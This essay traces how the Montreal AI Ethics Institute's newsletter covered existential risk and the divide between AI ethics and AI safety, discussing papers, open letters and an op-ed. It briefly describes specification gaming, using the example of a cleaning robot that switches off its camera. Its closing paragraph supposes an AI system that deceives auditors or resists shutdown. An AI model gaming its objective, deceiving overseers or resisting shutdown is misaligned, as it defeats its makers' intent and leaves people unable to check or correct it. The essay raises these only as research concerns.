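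MAIEI now describes the series as annual. It called for contributors to Volume 8, *Power, Fracture, Resistance*, in May 2026 and published it on 10 November. The volume has 62 contributions from 91 people in Africa, Asia, Europe, the Pacific and the Americas, including public servants, organisers and workers as well as researchers. They write about who exercised power over AI in 2026, where governance fell short and how communities pushed back. The contributors' geographic range partly addresses Gal's complaint of six years earlier.

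Firsthand accounts can include details that no summary of published papers would, such as how a rule affected a particular workplace. But people who answer a call from an ethics institute are not a representative sample of the people AI affects, and those with satisfactory experiences have less reason to write. The title also reflects what the editors, Butalid and Connor Wright, thought the pieces had in common.

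The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) states in a disclaimer that the views in Volume 8 belong to the individual contributors and are not necessarily its own, and that it does not guarantee the information is accurate or complete. It also asks anyone who cites a single piece to do so under the writer's name. This is clearer than the early volumes, which carried a general note that MAIEI's staff had mixed their own insights into the summaries and left readers to work out which sentences were whose.

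## Where did the newsletter stand on existential risk and the ethics–safety divide?

MAIEI seems never to have adopted an official position on existential risk. The Brief covered the subject in commentary by its editors, summaries of other people's papers and articles by guest writers, whose opinions are not necessarily MAIEI's.

People who put present harms first argue that these harms already affect identifiable people, and that researchers can measure them and regulators can act on them. A biased loan model turns away applicants today, while experts still dispute whether and how current systems could lead to human extinction. Many in AI ethics also suspect that companies like to discuss distant catastrophes because it makes their products sound powerful and distracts from the damage they do now. The safety side answers that extinction would be irreversible, so waiting for proof could mean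 waiting too long. They argue that the makers of a very capable system with the wrong goals might not get a second attempt, and that even a small chance of this would justify a lot of work.

Some critics of the extinction warnings think the danger has a different source. MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* outlines an essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the threat comes from the people in a position to control AI. They think the best protection is a strong research community that works on the better-understood risks of actual systems.

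### Two attempts to bridge the divide

MAIEI took up the dispute in the week it launched the Brief. The institute's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) summarizes a paper by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, who argue that "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels for what divides researchers. The labels combine several questions: whether to study today's systems or much more capable ones, immediate effects or lasting ones, well-established problems or speculative ones, and harms of every size or only extreme ones.

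Prunkl and Whittlestone treat each question as a scale, so a subject can be near-term on one and long-term on another. Facial recognition already exists, for instance, but a government that used it to crush all opposition might stay in power for generations. Plotting research on these scales also shows which subjects both camps neglect because they lie in between.

MAIEI called the paper "much needed" and wrote that each camp takes a reductionist view of the other's work. This unsigned comment is the closest MAIEI came to an editorial view of the dispute in the early years. It also calls the divide "artificial", which is too strong. By MAIEI's own account of the paper, the camps have deeper disagreements about values and facts, and better labels would only make these easier to see. MAIEI posted the summary on 9 March 2020, around the time it sent out edition #1, which probably included it,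 though that edition's title doesn't mention it.

The following year, MAIEI featured *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), a paper more concerned with what the two camps could do together. Stix and Maas summarised their own case for an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. People can agree on a particular policy for different reasons without settling their disagreement about principles. Stix and Maas recommend this when the available information can't resolve a disagreement and a shared practical problem is urgent. They mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an agreement that some scholars explain this way.

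Stix and Maas's argument for hurrying is political. In 2021 they thought governments were still deciding how to understand AI and which tools to use, and that these choices would soon become hard to change. If researchers competed for policymakers' attention as though it were limited, governments might start to see them as rival interest groups rather than as a body of experts. Stix and Maas support this with examples of earlier scientific communities in nanotechnology, biotechnology and arms control for missile defence, some of which cooperated while others split. They don't identify in their summary which ones succeeded, so its readers couldn't judge how well the examples apply to AI.

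They also admit that such agreements can be "brittle" when conditions change. For example, both camps might support a law requiring companies to have their AI systems audited, but their disagreement would return once the auditors had to choose between testing for racial bias and testing whether the systems could help someone build biological weapons.

Maas worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so MAIEI was giving space to someone from an institution on the safety side of the divide. MAIEI posted the summary on 2 February 2021 and later reprinted it in Volume 4. Subscribers very likely received it in a weekly edition in early February.

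### Safety in the early editions

The AI Ethics Brief covered technical safety from its first months, advertising an item on AI alignment in #7 and one on specification gaming in #8. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Specification gaming is one way it fails, in which the system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could switch off its camera. Safety researchers worry about this partly because a more capable system could find loopholes its makers never imagined.

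"Safety" did not always have this meaning in the Brief. The title of #34 includes a paper by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania on relations between the great powers. Gupta (2020) summarised it for MAIEI in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, which discusses military systems that fail unexpectedly in battle or have weaknesses an enemy can attack. The main remedy is for rival countries to agree on how to test such systems, for example on how to check that they can tell soldiers from civilians. Gupta cites the joint American and Soviet Apollo–Soyuz space mission as a precedent for cooperation between enemies, but warns that such cooperation might also help countries build more robust systems and deploy them faster.

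Gupta warned that AI could destabilise nuclear security, but he did not discuss extinction. He complained that people who discuss the risks of AI lack a common vocabulary and so talk past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone made a similar complaint about researchers.

The title of The AI Ethics Brief #98, published in 2022, included "research clusters in AI safety". The last edition of that year, #115, carried two summaries on safety. One covers a method for finding hazards in models that write code, including misuse and alignment problems. The other applies system safety, an engineering field that has studied software-based automation for decades, to AI governance. Its stated aim is to prevent "harm and injustice", which combines the language of the ethics and safety camps.

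The same edition mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just released. In an article on language models in chatbots, MAIEI criticized existing models for their opaque training, high cost, invented science and discriminatory content.

Safety was still a minor subject. Of the 89 edition titles in 2020, 2022 and 2023, six mention safety, safe deployment or AI alignment, and one of those is about Waymo's self-driving cars. Fairness or bias appears in 21. None of the 129 numbered titles from 2020 and from January 2022 to late November 2025 contains the word "existential" or "extinction". This suggests that MAIEI didn't think the subject of extinction would attract its readers. It doesn't prove that the editors rejected the idea of existential risk, since even the title of #115 omits the paper on system safety.

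### The letters of 2023

Two public appeals brought existential risk into the news in 2023. In March, an open letter urged AI companies to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 researchers, executives and others, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. The statement, written by the Center for AI Safety and quoted in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war.

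People inside and outside the safety camp signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The head of the Cambridge centre where Maas had worked signed it, as did Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Danielle Allen, the director of an ethics centre at Harvard. Some people signed without expecting or even wanting a pause.

No 2023 title of The AI Ethics Brief mentions either appeal, although others name the EU's AI Act and a White House executive order. The simplest explanation for the pause letter's absence may be that the newsletter was hardly publishing. The title of #117 begins with algorithmic recourse. Alfano (2023) discussed that subject on MAIEI's website on 22 May, in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*. If #117 carried that piece, MAIEI sent out only one numbered edition, #116, between New Year and late May. However,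 the Brief had already covered algorithmic recourse in #112, so the match could be a coincidence.

That explanation doesn't work as well for the extinction statement, because the newsletter must have come out often in the second half of the year to reach #138. Its titles still kept to subjects such as licences for responsible AI, military systems and generated art. They contain no attack on the other camp comparable to the first link in the 29 June issue of This Week in Responsible AI (2023), another newsletter in the field: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

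Some of the summaries from 2023 suggest an interest in common ground. Issue #125 listed a paper on making interdisciplinary dialogue about AI ethics more productive, along with a technical paper on teaching machines what people want when the goal is hard to write down, a central problem in alignment.

Gupta was more critical when he spoke for himself. TechTarget's *AI existential risk* quotes a 2023 interview in which he said he found it hard to sign letters that were mainly "virtue signaling without any tangible action". He thought they used up public attention and changed nothing. Because he ran the institute and wrote much of the newsletter, his opinion probably influenced what it published.

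Gupta's objection fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter, because the statement proposed no measures, while the letter asked for a specific pause of a set length. But the letter could not make companies comply, and TechTarget points out that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had both warned of the dangers, sped up their own efforts to build more general AI. Gupta was largely right about the practical effect. He was less fair to the purpose of a public warning, which can make a danger respectable to discuss before anyone has agreed on a remedy.

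MAIEI did work with others under the label of AI safety. It lists as a partner the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, organised by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). UNIDIR's *Abhishek Gupta*, a biography from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes him as a technical expert and member of the consortium. Membership would be odd for an institute that considered AI safety a mere distraction, though it doesn't commit an organisation to any estimate of the odds of extinction.

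### "Risks" and "harms"

*Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025), a guest op-ed that MAIEI posted on 16 March, was the most direct treatment of existential risk under Butalid. Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC, a project that studies the harms of AI, and Maki Kanayama is a privacy lawyer who contributes to it. The editors evidently wanted subscribers to read the op-ed, because they put "Risks vs. Harms" in the title of The AI Ethics Brief #160, which, going by the newsletter's fortnightly schedule, came out on 18 March.

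Pownall and Kanayama define harms as damage that has already occurred and risks as negative impacts still to come. They complain that companies and academics confuse the two. For example, a Microsoft list of harms includes "inadequate fail-safes", though a missing fail-safe causes no harm until something goes wrong. They also object that the International AI Safety Report, written for the Paris AI summit of 2025, described AIAAIC's own classification of harms as a classification of hazards.

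They believe the confusion lets a company that talks about risks appear responsible without answering for damage it has already done. They also think journalists prefer covering superintelligent machines to covering biased hiring software because the story is more exciting, and that some researchers prefer the subject because the mathematics is more interesting. Pownall and Kanayama conclude that existential risk has pushed everyday harms aside in debates about regulation. They call for a "dual focus" in governance, with laws against current harms first, together with research on existential risk that doesn't "overshadow urgent concerns".

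The distinction is useful for holding companies to account, since a victim of discrimination needs compensation rather than a risk assessment. But it doesn't separate ethics from safety. By the op-ed's definition, a biased hiring tool that a company plans to install next month is a risk, just as extinction is. Pownall and Kanayama start with a distinction about time but end up using it to separate ordinary dangers from speculative ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone had kept these two questions apart. Pownall and Kanayama also use their own terms inconsistently when they ask companies to reduce the "risks" of misinformation and job losses under a heading about present-day harms.

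The op-ed also needed evidence for its claim that existential risk drew attention away from present harms. It cites no law that legislators dropped, or grant that a funder moved, because of existential risk. Companies may well prefer to talk about the distant future, but this doesn't show that regulators listened to them at the expense of present victims.

### The editors since 2025

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's editors have shown their views on AI's future mostly in passing. *The AI Ethics Brief #171*, from August 2025, asked whether large language models as we know them were nearing their end. It cited the mixed reception of OpenAI's GPT-5, researchers who favour smaller specialised models, and philosophers who argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth. Language models improved rapidly over the following year, so the expectation that they would stall is a poor reason to set aside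 the safety side's concerns about losing control of AI.

The Brief has moved closer to those concerns by covering subjects that people in both camps care about, though for different reasons. Two issues from 2025, #156 and #169, had titles about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and #156 asked where the governance was. The subjects of #184, in February 2026, included Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its model should think and behave. Two weeks later, #185 was about AI in war.

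A 2026 Tech Futures column is titled "At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". "Fear, uncertainty and doubt" is an old name for sales tactics that frighten customers, and "frontier" is the industry's word for its most advanced models. The title suggests suspicion of companies' warnings, a common theme on the ethics side.

### Is there room for both?

People on the safety side usually reply to publications like the Brief that nobody has to choose between addressing extinction risk and addressing other harms. The Center for AI Safety's statement puts extinction "alongside" other dangers rather than above them, and some policies help with both. Stix and Maas named five projects the two camps could share, and the Brief had material on each.

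| Shared project in Stix and Maas | Examples from the Brief |
|---|---|
| Learning how governments make AI policy | Public sessions on an EU white paper (#9) |
| Finding out which policy tools work | Ethics checklists (#2), "Auditing the auditors" (#113) |
| Deciding how to publish risky research | Sessions with Partnership on AI (#9) |
| Protecting public debate | Ten titles on false information in 2020 |
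| Aligning AI with the values of different groups | Ubuntu (#9), Claude's constitution (#184) |

MAIEI was therefore doing much of what Stix and Maas recommended, sometimes before they recommended it, and without having to decide how likely extinction is. Another reason for the two camps to cooperate is that both now face people who want AI to advance as fast as possible with little regulation.

Even where the two sides shared policies, the newsletter had to choose its priorities, because its space and its readers' time were limited. MAIEI mostly covered systems already in use, which was reasonable for a small institute whose members knew those systems well. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan would go further and count such work as protection against existential risk. They are partly right, since a regulator that has learned to audit a hiring tool will be better prepared to audit something more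 dangerous.

But their argument assumes that people will remain able to control the systems. If a future system could deceive its auditors or resist being switched off, experience with loan models would be of limited help, and it would matter less who ran the system. Someone has to work on that problem before such a system exists. The Brief introduced readers to the beginnings of the problem in 2020, with alignment in #7 and specification gaming in #8, but its titles rarely returned to it over the next five years.
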